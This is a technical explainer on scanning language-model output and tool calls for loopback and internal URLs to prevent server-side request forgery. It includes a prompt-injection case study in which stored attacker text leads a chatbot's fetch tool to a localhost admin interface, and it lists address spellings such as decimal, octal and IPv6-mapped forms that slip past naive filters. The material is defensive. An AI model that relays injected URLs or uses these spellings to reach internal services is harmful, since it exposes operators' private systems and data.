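# Detecting internal and loopback URLs in language model output

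## How a URL in model output becomes a network request

Large language models sometimes write web addresses (URLs) that other software then requests. For example, an assistant summarising an article may put the article's URL in a call to a page-reading tool, and a coding agent may write the address of a test server it has just started. Most of these URLs lead to public websites, but a few lead to the machine making the request, to an organisation's internal network, or to a service that its operator never meant strangers to reach. Detecting internal and loopback URLs means recognising these few in the generated text before any program connects to them.

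An output scanner inspects a model's text or tool calls and flags or blocks whatever breaks a rule. It can run inside the application or at a gateway, a proxy that passes prompts and responses between the application and the model. It checks outbound URLs, which are web addresses in model output that a program may request. Because it checks them before any connection exists, how well it can assess a connection depends on how much of it the URL's text determines. The text of `http://127.0.0.1:8000/status` determines nearly everything about the connection, but the text of many other URLs determines much less.

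### The parts of a URL

In that example, the scheme, `http`, specifies the protocol, and the host, `127.0.0.1`, is the machine to contact. The port, `8000`, selects one of the many services that a machine may run, and the path, `/status`, identifies a particular resource on that service. If a URL omits the port, the scheme's default applies. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the internet standard for the syntax, gives `http` a default port of 80, and `https` uses 443.

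The host is the most important part of the URL for detection, and it can be either an address literal or a host name. An address literal is a numeric IP address written directly into the URL, such as `127.0.0.1`. The network cannot route to a host name, such as `example.com`, until some program looks it up and obtains an IP address. The address `127.0.0.1` is a loopback address, which a machine uses to reach itself, and anyone who knows the convention can recognize it from the text alone.

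A string like `127.0.0.1` also satisfies the grammar's rule for names, so the standard treats anything that matches the IPv4 pattern as an address. Only four decimal numbers from 0 to 255 fit that pattern, though Berners-Lee notes that some platforms interpret other dotted forms. The standard also allows user information before the host, separated by an @ sign, and warns that someone can craft it to look like a trusted domain. A scanner therefore has to parse the URL rather than just search it for a familiar name.

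### From generated text to connection

The example address is a string in a reply when the model first writes it. A URL identifies something, but using one does not imply that anything will be retrieved.

The application, not the model, makes the network request. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the usual sequence. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call containing a tool's name and its arguments in JSON, a structured text format. The application runs the corresponding code, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or further tool calls. In the running example, the call might name a tool `fetch_page` and set its one argument, `url`, to the loopback address.

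This is a good point for an output scanner to act, because no request has gone out yet. The scanner has the tool's name and the exact string, so it doesn't have to work out where a URL begins and ends in prose. It must check every call, since one response can contain several and the loop may run many times. However, the call doesn't show which address a host name will resolve to or what the tool's code will do with the string.

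The tool's definition also acts as a control, at an earlier stage. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already knows, and to structure arguments so that invalid states cannot occur. If a ticket shop's tool accepts an event number and builds the URL in code, the model does not choose the address, though the code must still check that it received a number. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe the failure in which a model supplies a URL where the application expected an identifier, and the application follows it. OpenAI's strict mode makes a call match the declared format, but this does not help if the format is free text, because a loopback URL is a valid string.

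The fetcher, which makes the request on the model's behalf, then splits the URL into its parts. A check at this point can use the host exactly as the fetcher parsed it. *Secure URL Fetching*, from the documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models, describes such a check for URLs that arrive in a model provider's responses. The check rejects numeric loopback and private addresses, along with a few names such as `localhost`. It doesn't perform a DNS lookup, so it would reject the example address but accept a public-looking name that resolves to the same address.

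An address literal needs no name lookup. For a name such as `status.example.com`, the fetcher's machine must first find one or more IP addresses. In the standard, Berners-Lee leaves the lookup method to the operating system, which may consult the Domain Name System (DNS), a local table of hosts or something else, so the same name can lead to different addresses on different machines. A check can compare the addresses with a list of forbidden ones only after the lookup. The connection must then use the checked addresses, because a second lookup may return different ones (DNS rebinding). In the code that opens the connection, the optional transport that AI SDK recommends examines every IPv4 and IPv6 address that DNS returns, refuses the request if any is in a rejected range, and otherwise connects using those same results.

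Then the operating system opens a connection to an address and a port. The destination is now fixed, however the URL was written, so egress control can act on it. Egress control means rules that a host, proxy or firewall enforces on outgoing connections. AI SDK's documentation describes it as the broadest protection because it covers every library and runtime, including code that doesn't check URLs itself. A firewall at the edge of the network can't block the request in the example, though, because loopback traffic stays inside the machine.

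The server may respond with a redirect, which tells the fetcher to request a different URL. If the fetcher follows it, the process repeats from the parsing step with a URL that never appeared in the model's output, so an output scanner could not have checked it. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page in a reference work for web developers, gives the example of a public site that exists only to redirect visitors to a `localhost` address. The fetcher has to refuse redirects or apply the same checks to each new URL as to the first.

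### Server-side request forgery

The underlying security problem, server-side request forgery (SSRF), is older than language models. In SSRF, an attacker gets a server to send a request to a place that the server can reach but the attacker cannot. MITRE's *CWE-918*, the SSRF entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, locates the fault in a server that receives a URL and retrieves it without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), from a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, adds that the attack works even when a firewall or a VPN protects the target, because the server is already inside the protected network.

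In MDN's example, a web application fetches an image from any URL a visitor provides. If the visitor provides `http://localhost:443/admin/org.png`, the server fetches that file and returns its contents, even though the visitor's own computer can't reach it.

Internal services are often poorly defended against requests of this kind. A textbook chapter, *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), points out that administrators may leave authentication off on an internal database because no outside host can connect to it, and that where a service does require authentication, the server making the request may supply it automatically. OWASP's *Top Ten Proactive Controls 2024* (2024) notes that many servers run local services on `localhost`, often with no authentication. The chapter's main example is the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One. An attacker induced a service in Amazon's cloud to query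 the metadata service, an internal endpoint at 169.254.169.254 that can give credentials to a virtual machine. The attacker used the credentials to gain further access and obtained personal and financial information on more than 100 million people.

A model with a fetching tool fits this pattern closely. MITRE rates the weakness "Often Prevalent" in AI and machine learning, and lists its prevalence in web servers as undetermined. Mohiuddin's Internet-Draft on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, collects public reports of tool servers that pass a URL argument straight to an HTTP client without checking the IP address. The model's choice of URL can come from someone else, though the developer of such a tool may well think of the model as the user.

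In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that a model processes so that the model follows them against its operator's intentions. The attacker can type the instructions into a chat or hide them in a document or web page that the model will later read. The attack works because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data in a prompt.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C treats prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged party tricks a more privileged component into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". The designer should therefore assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and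 should constrain the tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code whose output does not depend on a model. He also repeats a rule of thumb from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, a model that has just read a stranger's product review should be able to reach only the network addresses that the stranger could reach.

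Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small application in which a chatbot acts as the deputy. The chatbot answers questions about concerts, and its one tool takes a URL, sends a GET request (the ordinary request for reading a page) and returns the response body, cut to a fixed length. An administrative interface on the same server listens only on 127.0.0.1 and can list and delete users. The attacker can write to the chatbot and store text such as a review, but has no credentials and cannot reach the administrative interface directly. The chatbot's tool can reach it because the tool runs on the server. The researchers deliberately left out any check on addresses to study how models behave without one.

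In this design, the attacker supplies the target URL and the model relays it, so the address appears in the tool call, where a scanner can read it. Some of TicketOracle's administrative routes delete a record on a simple GET request and return nothing. Hiding the response from the attacker would not undo the deletion, so a control has to act before the request is sent.

### Which machine is localhost?

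The name `localhost` and the address 127.0.0.1 mean "this machine", which depends on where the request starts. In TicketOracle, it is the application server. If the fetcher runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container with its own network, the loopback address normally leads back to the sandbox, which may have nothing to reach except the agent's own test server. If the fetcher sends its requests through a proxy that makes the connection, `localhost` can mean the proxy. AI SDK's documentation notes that when an application passes a URL to a model provider to download, the provider's service makes the request, so protections on the application's own server don't apply. In a link that a person clicks, `localhost` is that person's computer.

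A scanner at a gateway receives the same characters in all these cases. Unless its configuration includes the fetcher's location, it can report that the URL points to a loopback address, but not what is listening there.

Whether a URL causes a request at all depends on where it appears in the output. A URL in the text of a chat reply causes no traffic until a reader follows it. But if the chat interface renders the output as a web page, the browser usually requests any image address in it as soon as it draws the page, without a click. The request starts from the user's machine and can reach whatever that machine can reach, including an office intranet. Because no server sends the request, this is not strictly SSRF. It is closer to cross-site request forgery, which the *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* chapter describes as getting a visitor's browser to make a request that the visitor did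 not intend. If the interface first downloads images through its own server, that server makes the request and the SSRF risk returns. A URL in a tool call goes to the fetcher, which requests it from its own network position and sometimes with its own credentials. A scanner that extracts every URL without recording whether it came from a sentence, an image tag or a tool argument therefore loses much of the information needed to judge the risk.

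*Silent Egress* (2026) examines a different problem, in which an agent leaks data to an attacker's public host. Rules about internal addresses do not catch this attack.

Among the URLs it covers, a scanner can flag a harmless one (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). The same URL can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. AI SDK's documentation uses `http://127.0.0.1:8000` as an example of a private endpoint that a developer has configured and trusts. In the running example, TicketOracle's administrative interface, which the attacker wants to reach, is at the same address. A rule that treats this address the same way everywhere will either block the developer or let the attacker in. Whether the address should be trusted depends on who chose it, which is why the same documentation tells developers never to derive their list of trusted endpoints from model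 output.

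## What address standards settle about loopback and internal ranges

When the host in a URL is a literal IP address, a scanner can calculate whether it is a loopback or internal address. An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, usually written as four decimal numbers each representing 8 bits, and an IPv6 address is a 128-bit number. Internet standards reserve certain blocks of these numbers for special purposes, so the scanner checks whether the address falls inside one of the loopback or internal blocks.

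### The address classes

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which coordinates the internet's address space, publishes the official lists of special-purpose addresses in two registries, *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009) and a matching one for IPv6 (IANA, 2006). Each entry gives the RFC that defines the block (RFCs are the numbered documents that contain internet standards) and several yes-or-no properties. An address is "forwardable" if a router may pass traffic for it between external interfaces. It is "globally reachable" if that traffic may also leave a particular administrative domain, such as a company's network. IANA marks every block in this table as not globally reachable.

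| Class | Block | Addresses covered | RFC | Forwardable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 loopback | 127.0.0.0/8 | 127.0.0.0 to 127.255.255.255 | 1122 | No |
| IPv4 private use | 10.0.0.0/8 | 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255 | 1918 | Yes |
| IPv4 private use | 172.16.0.0/12 | 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255 | 1918 | Yes |
| IPv4 private use | 192.168.0.0/16 | 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255 | 1918 | Yes |
| IPv4 link-local, including the metadata address 169.254.169.254 | 169.254.0.0/16 | 169.254.0.0 to 169.254.255.255 | 3927 | No |
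| Shared carrier space | 100.64.0.0/10 | 100.64.0.0 to 100.127.255.255 | 6598 | Yes |
| "This network", including the unspecified address 0.0.0.0 | 0.0.0.0/8 | 0.0.0.0 to 0.255.255.255 | 791, 1122 | No |
| IPv6 loopback | ::1/128 | ::1 only | 4291 | No |
| IPv6 unspecified | ::/128 | :: only | 4291 | No |
| IPv6 unique local | fc00::/7 | first piece fc00 to fdff | 4193 | Yes |
| IPv6 link-local | fe80::/10 | first piece fe80 to febf | 4291 | No |

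The IPv4 loopback block contains 16,777,216 addresses, whereas IPv6 has a single loopback address. A rule that matches only 127.0.0.1 therefore misses almost the whole IPv4 block.

The three private blocks are for machines that outsiders have no need to reach. *Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz et al., 1996) gives the examples of cash registers and the arrival and departure displays at a large airport. Any organisation can use these blocks without asking a registry, so 10.0.0.5 can be a printer in one company and a payroll database in another. A scanner cannot determine which from the address alone.

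Routers do not forward link-local traffic, so a link-local address works only between machines on the same network link. The usual metadata address is in the link-local block, so a scanner that rejects the block needs no separate rule for that address. However, some cloud providers put their metadata service elsewhere. tt_shared's *url_guard.rs*, a Rust source file that checks customer-supplied URLs, includes a test for Alibaba's metadata address, 100.100.100.200. That address belongs to the shared carrier space, which internet providers use to put many customers behind one public address. Cisco's *SSRF protection*, the documentation for its DefenseClaw guard, lists the loopback, private, link-local and unique local ranges as blocked for webhooks, but not the carrier space.

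IANA lists 0.0.0.0 as an invalid destination address. Some operating systems still accept connections to it and deliver the traffic to the local machine, so a scanner should treat it like a loopback address.

Rejecting every address that IANA marks as not globally reachable mostly works. However, entries can overlap, so a scanner has to apply the most specific one. For example, 192.0.0.0/24 is not globally reachable, but the single address 192.0.0.9 inside it is. The registries also include blocks reserved for documentation, such as 192.0.2.0/24 and 2001:db8::/32. A model that writes tutorials may well use these addresses, and should, so a scanner that labels them "internal" will produce misleading alerts. The rule also misses some IPv6 addresses that contain IPv4 addresses.

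### Testing membership with a mask

The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share. In 172.16.0.0/12, the first 12 bits are fixed and the other 20 can take any value. To test whether an address is in this block, a program keeps the address's first 12 bits, sets the rest to zero and checks whether the result equals 172.16.0.0.

The program does this with a mask, a number whose bits are 1 where the address bits matter and 0 elsewhere. The mask for a /12 block is 255.240.0.0. The AND operation compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 1 only where both bits are 1.

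Take 172.20.5.9. The first 8 bits are the number 172, which matches. The other 4 fixed bits are the top half of the second number, which is 20:

```
 20 = 0001 0100
240 = 1111 0000
AND = 0001 0000 = 16
```

For 172.20.5.9, the second number is 20, and 20 AND 240 is 16, so the address is in the private block 172.16.0.0/12. For 172.32.1.1, the second number is 32, or 0010 0000 in binary, and 32 AND 240 is 32. That address is outside the block and is an ordinary public address under the standards.

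The check in tt_shared does the same calculation. The first number must be 172, and the bitwise AND of the second number with 240 must be 16. Its tests cover both sides of the upper boundary, where the check should reject 172.31.255.255 and accept 172.32.0.1. For the carrier space, 100.64.0.0/10, the mask for the second number is 192. Alibaba's address 100.100.100.200 is in that range because 100 AND 192 is 64.

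Matching the text of an address is an unreliable way to tell whether it is private. A rule that flags every address starting with "172." is wrong for 15 out of 16 of them, because only those whose second number is 16 to 31 are private. ARIN, the registry that allocates addresses in North America, warns against such overly broad filters in *IPv4 Private Address Space and Filtering*, since registries have issued neighbouring addresses to other users. A rule that flags anything starting with "10." also matches `10.example.com`, which is a host name, not an address.

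Prefix matching works even less well on IPv6 text. The unique local block fc00::/7 fixes only the first 7 bits, so it also covers addresses that begin with fd, and a search for "fc" misses half of the block. The same search wrongly flags `fc::1`, because IPv6 notation drops leading zeros and the first piece of that address is 00fc, not fc00.

### Why one address has several spellings

A mask test works on a number, but a URL contains text, and the familiar dotted form is only one of several ways to write the same number. Berners-Lee explains that many programs pass the host to an operating system routine that accepts a much wider range of IPv4 formats than the URI standard does. These routines may accept fewer than four parts, with the last part filling the remaining bytes, and some also accept octal or hexadecimal numbers.

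Consider 127.0.0.1 as a single decimal number. Each of the four parts is one byte, so its value depends on its position, just as a digit's value does in ordinary decimal notation:

127 × 256³ + 0 × 256² + 0 × 256 + 1 = 2,130,706,433

The URL `http://2130706433/` leads to the same place as `http://127.0.0.1/` in any program that accepts an IPv4 address written as a single number. A scanner that only searches for the text "127." will miss it. To detect it, a scanner can convert the host to a 32-bit number and apply the /8 mask, which keeps the top 8 bits. Here those bits equal 127, so the address is loopback.

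The two main URL standards treat the host `2130706433` differently. Under the grammar in Berners-Lee, it does not fit the IPv4 pattern and counts as a name. WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that web browsers follow, defines an IPv4 parser that converts it to 127.0.0.1. A scanner built on the first standard might therefore pass the string on as an unknown host name, and a fetcher built on the second would then connect to the machine it runs on.

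Browser developers had a practical reason for defining the parser, which Simon Sapin raised in a 2014 discussion on the bug tracker of W3C, another web standards body. System routines on some platforms support "exotic IPv4 syntax" that browsers might want to reject, normalise or look up as a name. WHATWG had added its parser by July 2015, when its editor Anne van Kesteren (2015) described the other forms as "no longer non-standard, though still non-conforming". This means that people should not write these forms, but software that follows the standard must parse them.

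The WHATWG parser splits the host at the dots and accepts one to four parts. It reads a part as hexadecimal if it starts with 0x, as octal if it starts with 0 but not 0x, and as decimal otherwise. Every part except the last must be 255 or less and supplies one byte. The last part supplies the remaining bytes, and parsing fails if its value is too large for them.

Octal causes a further difficulty because the same text can mean two different addresses. Under the WHATWG rules, `010.0.0.1` is the public address 8.0.0.1, since 010 in octal is 8. A program that ignores leading zeros reads it as the private address 10.0.0.1. Converting addresses to numbers does not help if the scanner and the fetcher convert them differently. Karl, a participant in the WHATWG discussions, warns that such mismatches between old and new standards can enable SSRF attacks.

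### Canonicalisation in order

The remedy is canonicalisation, which means converting every accepted spelling to one standard form before checking it. Berners-Lee recommends filtering on the numeric value of an address and not on the beginning or end of its text. Combined with the WHATWG parsing rules, this gives the following procedure:

1. Split the URL into its parts and take the host. Do this before decoding any percent-encoded characters (such as `%2E` for a dot), because a decoded character could look like a delimiter and change where the host ends.
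2. If the host is in square brackets, parse it as an IPv6 address and go to step 5. If parsing fails, reject the URL.
3. Otherwise, decode the percent-encoded characters and convert non-ASCII characters to their ASCII equivalents.
4. Check the last part of the host, ignoring a single dot at the end. If it is a number, parse the whole host as an IPv4 address, and reject the URL if this fails. If it is not a number, the host is a host name, and address arithmetic cannot classify it.
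5. If an IPv6 address contains an IPv4 address, extract the IPv4 address and test it as well.
6. Compare the resulting numbers with the blocked ranges, using masks.
7. Write the address back in its standard form, rebuild the URL and pass this version to the fetcher.

Decoding has to come before the check on the last part because characters that are not ordinary digits can turn into digits. In *Report a validation error for IPv4 addresses from non-ASCII input*, van Kesteren (2026) notes that the WHATWG parser silently converts characters such as full-width and circled digits, then reads the result as a normal IPv4 address. His change makes the parser report a validation error for these hosts. The error does not block them, because a validation error in the WHATWG standard is a kind of warning, and parsing continues unless the standard explicitly stops it.

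A scanner can accept fewer forms of IPv4 address than a browser does. WHATWG defines a valid IPv4 address as four decimal numbers from 0 to 255, each in its shortest form. Ordinary software seldom has a reason to write an address any other way, so the scanner can reject a URL whose host parses as IPv4 but wasn't originally written in this form, without checking the range. It then doesn't need to determine how the fetcher will read an ambiguous address such as `010.0.0.1`.

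The check in step 4 leaves no uncertain cases between names and addresses. Under the WHATWG rules, a host whose last part is a number is either a valid IPv4 address or an error. For example, the parser rejects `example.255` rather than treating it as a name. A scanner that follows the same rule never sends a number in an unusual format to the code that handles host names.

Developers don't need to write this parser themselves. The Rust library rust-url follows the WHATWG steps and returns a host already classified as a name, an IPv4 address or an IPv6 address. The guard in tt_shared parses each URL with such a library before it tests any range, so its short list of masks also works for addresses in other spellings.

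The validation function in tt_shared returns only success or an error, and the calling code still has the original string. If that code passes the string to a different HTTP library, the library may parse it differently. Returning the canonical URL or the parsed address avoids this mismatch.

### IPv4 addresses inside IPv6

An IPv6 address is long enough to contain a complete IPv4 address, and several standards embed one this way while networks move from IPv4 to IPv6. An IPv6 address can therefore be outside every IPv6 range in the table and still lead to an internal IPv4 machine.

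The simplest case is an IPv4-mapped address, which lets software written for IPv6 handle IPv4 addresses. It has 80 zero bits, then 16 one bits (`ffff` in hexadecimal), then the 32 bits of the IPv4 address. The mapped form of 127.0.0.1 is `::ffff:127.0.0.1`. The four bytes of 127.0.0.1 are 7f, 00, 00 and 01 in hexadecimal, so `::ffff:7f00:1` is the same mapped address.

Canonicalisation alone makes the loopback address `::ffff:127.0.0.1` harder to recognise. The WHATWG standard specifies hexadecimal for every IPv6 piece, so the canonical text is `::ffff:7f00:1` even if the original contained "127.0.0.1". The scanner has to extract the last 32 bits and run the IPv4 test on them. Here they equal 2,130,706,433, the same value as 127.0.0.1, which the mask test places in the loopback block.

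Translation addresses are the gap in the rule based on global reachability. They let machines on an IPv6 network contact IPv4 servers through a translator. Their standard block is 64:ff9b::/96, again with the IPv4 address in the last 32 bits. IANA marks this block as globally reachable, which fits its normal purpose of reaching public servers, but a program can embed any IPv4 address, including a private one. Whether the request then arrives depends on the translator's configuration, which a scanner can't determine. The safe approach is to extract the IPv4 address and apply the same rules as for any other IPv4 address. tt_shared does this for both mapped and translation addresses by passing the extracted address to its ordinary IPv4 function.

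The registry lists three other blocks that need attention:

- 64:ff9b:1::/48 is also for translation, but IANA marks it as not globally reachable, so a scanner can reject all of it.
- 2002::/16 belongs to 6to4, an older method of carrying IPv6 traffic over IPv4 networks. The IPv4 address comes directly after the first 16 bits instead of at the end.
- 2001::/32 belongs to Teredo, another such method, which has its own address layout.

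IANA does not say whether the 6to4 and Teredo blocks are globally reachable and refers readers to the underlying standards. A scanner could decode both address layouts, but rejecting both blocks is simpler, and an agent that reads ordinary web pages is unlikely to need either. IANA lists the IPv4 block for 6to4 relays as deprecated, with a termination date of March 2015.

### Internal machines at public-looking addresses

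Even perfect canonicalisation can't find an internal machine whose address is outside the special-purpose blocks. There are several ordinary reasons for this to happen.

Organisations may use public addresses for internal machines. Rekhter and colleagues wrote in 1996 that it had been typical to give globally unique addresses to all hosts that used the internet protocols, whether or not outsiders needed to reach them. An organisation with a large public block can still do this and rely on a firewall to keep outsiders away. A fetcher inside the firewall can reach these internal servers, but a scanner that uses only the standard ranges cannot distinguish them from public websites.

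Rekhter and colleagues also describe enterprises that were not connected to the internet and numbered their machines with addresses that nobody had assigned to them. Some of these addresses already belonged to other enterprises. On such a network, a URL with a public address may lead to an internal machine instead of one belonging to the address's registered owner.

The remedy in both cases is to add the organisation's own internal ranges to the scanner's list. The same mask test works for them. Getting the ranges is the difficult part, because no global registry of special-purpose addresses lists them and only the people who run the network can supply them.

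Cloud providers create a similar problem with addresses for their own platforms. Virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud use 168.63.129.16 to communicate with the platform, including for name lookups, health checks and obtaining an IP address. None of the blocks in the table contains it. Microsoft's *What is IP address 168.63.129.16?* explains that Azure customers can choose any address space for their private networks, so a private platform address could clash with one a customer already uses. Microsoft therefore chose a unique public address, which it calls a "virtual public IP address".

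Microsoft states that the downloadable files of Azure's IP ranges do not include 168.63.129.16, so a developer cannot rely on them to find such addresses. The files also omit a second platform address, fe80::1234:5678:9abc, but the link-local rule in the table covers it. The scanner needs a separate entry for 168.63.129.16, and one entry is enough because the address is the same in every region and does not change.

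Blocking 168.63.129.16 for a whole Azure virtual machine would be a mistake. According to Microsoft's *Azure IP address 168.63.129.16 overview*, the agent software on the machine needs to reach this address on ports 80 and 32526, and blocking it can cause unexpected behaviour. Azure's network security groups, the firewall rules that customers usually configure, do not apply to traffic on those two ports. A firewall on the machine can block the address, but it will block the agent along with the model's fetcher unless its rules distinguish between programs. A check in the fetcher avoids this problem because it affects only the model's requests.

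The range an address belongs to does not show whether a machine exists at that address or whether the fetcher can reach it. IANA notes that a listing in its registry does not guarantee that an address is routable in any particular network. For example, a model might copy 192.168.1.1 from a router manual into a tool call, and the request might time out.

An address being in a loopback or internal range doesn't show whether a request to it is harmful, since a developer's trusted test server and an attacker's target can have the same address. Testing the address against the range's mask ignores the path, the request method, the credentials and who chose the URL.

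## What port numbers and host names leave undecided

A test on an address literal gives the same result on every network because internet standards fix what the loopback and private blocks are for. A port number is weaker evidence, since whoever runs a machine decides which program listens on which port. The number suggests what kind of service may be listening, but not where the machine is. Port 6379, the usual port for the Redis database, could be open on a private server at 10.0.0.5 or on a rented server that anyone can reach.

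### Port ranges and default ports

IANA's *Service Name and Transport Protocol Port Number Registry* divides port numbers into System Ports (0 to 1023), User Ports (1024 to 49151) and Dynamic or Private Ports (49152 to 65535). Web ports 80 and 443 are System Ports, while Redis and most test servers use User Ports. Nobody can register Dynamic Ports, and Schwartz (2021) notes that short-lived servers commonly use them.

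Registering a port number does not stop other programs from listening on it. Unix systems do reserve ports 1 to 1023 for processes with administrator rights, as *Port 1024* (Nordstrom, 2002) explained to users of the web proxy Squid. A low port number has therefore traditionally meant that an administrator started the service. Any user's program, including a coding agent, can take any free port above 1023.

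Most URLs contain no port, so a scanner has to fill in the default before it applies a port rule. The code in agent.ceo's *SSRF Protection in AI Agent Tools* (2026), a vendor's blog post, uses the URL's port if there is one, and otherwise 443 for `https` and 80 for `http`. Without this step, `https://example.com/` and `https://example.com:443/` could get different verdicts, although both use port 443 on the same host.

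### What counts as a nonstandard port

A rule against "nonstandard" ports needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the public web. West (2021) counted ports in the HTTP Archive, a regular crawl of public websites. Of the URLs that desktop pages requested in February 2021, 99.943% specified no port, so about one in 1,750 did. Port 8080 was the most common at 0.0076%, followed by 8443 at 0.0038%. Ports 3000 and 8000 each accounted for less than 0.001%.

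Ports 8080, 8000 and 3000 serve public sites, though rarely. Administrative panels often use them too, and developers habitually use them for test servers, so these ports can be common in a coding agent's output.

West's count also can't show which ports matter inside a network. In a reply, Rice (2021) warned of missing important ports that nobody uses on the public internet, such as 3128, a common proxy port. Port 3128 is not among the 50 most common entries West listed.

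Internal services can also use the standard ports. A company wiki may run on port 443 like any other website, and the usual URL of the cloud metadata service contains no port, so it defaults to port 80.

### Three port policies

A scanner can block the usual ports of databases and similar services, allow only 80 and 443, or raise a risk score when an unusual port appears together with an internal address. The table applies each policy to the text of some sample URLs, without a separate address check.

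| URL and what is there | Block service ports | Allow only 80 and 443 | Score port with address |
|---|---|---|---|
| `http://127.0.0.1:6379/`, Redis on its usual port | Blocks | Blocks | Raises score |
| `http://10.0.0.5:7000/`, Redis on another port | Passes | Blocks | Raises score |
| `http://cache.example.com:6379/`, a name with a private address | Blocks | Blocks | No change |
| `http://127.0.0.1:3000/`, a developer's test server | Passes | Blocks | Raises score |
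| `https://example.com:8443/`, a public site | Passes | Blocks | No change |
| `https://10.0.0.5/`, an internal wiki | Passes | Passes | No change |
| `http://169.254.169.254/`, the metadata service | Passes | Passes | No change |

The last two rows are the most important. No port policy detects an internal service that runs on a default port, as the metadata service does.

The agent.ceo blocklist covers 15 service ports, including Redis (6379), PostgreSQL (5432), MySQL (3306) and MongoDB (27017). Its main advantage is that it works even when a scanner can't tell where a host name leads. The scanner can still block `cache.example.com` on port 6379, since an ordinary web page is unlikely to be there. The policy misses services on ports outside the list, including most administrative panels. It blocks few legitimate URLs, although a few of the listed services, such as the search engine Elasticsearch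 on 9200, use HTTP, and an agent may have a good reason to query one.

Web browsers have used port blocklists for years for a different purpose, which is to keep HTTP requests away from services that use other protocols. Some of these services will still act on parts of an HTTP request. Squid's *common security pitfalls* gives the example of email, whose sending protocol is similar enough to HTTP that someone may be able to relay a message through a web proxy. WHATWG's Fetch Standard, which specifies how browsers make requests, therefore lists blocked ports. Chromium's *port util* (2012), the corresponding source file in the project behind Chrome, refers to that standard and lists 81 ports, mostly for mail, file transfer, remote login and chat. One is port 0, which a comment marks as missing from the standard and which Van Kesteren (2025) proposed adding.

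Chromium's port list would be a poor substitute for agent.ceo's. Only three ports appear on both, all for mail (25, 465 and 587). Chromium's list omits the usual Redis and PostgreSQL ports, so a scanner that used it would not flag them.

Even a short blocklist can break things. In *Intent to Ship*, Rice (2021) announced that Chrome would block port 554 to counter an attack called NAT Slipstream 2.0. Chrome had blocked this port before, but unblocked it after enterprise users complained. Rice advised developers to use ports 80 and 443, and said the main risk was having to block more ports in future.

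West proposed that browsers replace their growing blocklist with an allowlist of ports in common use. The strictest version would allow only the two default ports, 80 and 443. It would stop requests to databases and test servers on all other ports, including ports that nobody has added to a blocklist. On West's figures, it would affect at most about 0.06% of requests on the public web, but it would block a coding agent from almost every test server.

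The replies to West show why exceptions accumulate. Schwartz argued that an allowlist must include at least all the dynamic ports, which are a quarter of all port numbers. In Rice's thread, another participant described a privacy setup that puts a local service on a random 127.x.y.z address and a random port.

Squid's default rules also restrict ports, but much more loosely than this policy. The copy of Squid's configuration in OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, defines `Safe_ports` as nine low ports and everything from 1025 to 65535. That is over 98% of all port numbers, including the default ports for Redis and PostgreSQL. Nordstrom explained that the limit exists to prevent users from abusing other systems, especially email, through the proxy. Jeffries (2017) proposed making 21, 80 and 443 Squid's built-in safe ports, which would be much closer to the strict policy.

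Squid has a stricter rule for CONNECT, the method a client uses to ask a proxy to open a tunnel, normally for `https`. By default, Squid permits tunnels only to port 443. In *How to unblock a port*, Moe (2014) reports that Squid rejected an `https` site on port 2083 even though `Safe_ports` included that port. Behind such a proxy, the port rules alone would block a fetcher from a public `https` site on port 8443 but let it send a plain `http` request to a database on port 6379.

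To protect internal services, Squid relies on the address. Its recommended rules deny requests to `localhost` and to link-local addresses on every port.

Scoring the port together with the address does not raise the score of public sites on unusual ports. Chromium has a stricter version of this policy, which blocks the connection instead of raising a score. When the feature is on, the browser compares the port with a configurable list only if the destination is a loopback or unspecified address. Chromium's *port util unittest* puts three ports on that list and checks that the browser allows a connection to the public address 8.8.8.8.

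Chromium applies the check to the endpoint of the connection, so it also works for host names. A scanner that reads only text has no address for `cache.example.com`, so it can't raise the score. It may also have the wrong port. Benjamin, another participant in the discussion of West's proposal, pointed out that a server's Alt-Svc response header or certain DNS records can send a client to an endpoint other than the one in the URL. He concluded that port rules must also cover the endpoint the client connects to.

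Another weakness of the combined score is that it rises most reliably for developers' own test servers, which normally use an unusual port on a loopback address. The score is useful for deciding which alerts a person should read first, but it shouldn't replace the address check. A scanner can sensibly reject internal addresses on every port unless someone has approved them, and use the service-port blocklist for host names, where it has little other information.

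### Names that a scanner can recognise from text

A few host names are reserved for local use. `localhost` and every name ending in `.localhost` refer to the machine itself. Devices use `.local` names to find one another on the same network link without a central DNS server, and ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, reserved `.internal` for private networks in 2024. A public website can't use any of these names, so a scanner can classify them without a DNS lookup.

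LM Studio's *urlGuard.ts*, which guards a page-fetching tool on a user's own computer, blocks `localhost` and names ending in `.local` or `.internal`. It also blocks `.lan`, `.intranet`, `.home` and `.corp`, which many private networks use by convention. Treating these endings as internal is a reasonable guess on a personal computer, where a page the model just read may direct it to a router or an office application.

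A host name check has to compare whole parts of the name. A search for the words "localhost" or "internal" would flag `localhost.example.com` and `internal.example.com`, which are ordinary names under `example.com`. A host name may also end in a dot or have further parts before `.localhost`. The text check in LM Studio matches only the complete name `localhost`, so it misses `localhost.` and `app.localhost`, and the tool depends on a later address lookup to stop them. A text check can catch both by removing one final dot, converting the name to lower case, and then testing for either the exact name `localhost` or the ending `.localhost`.

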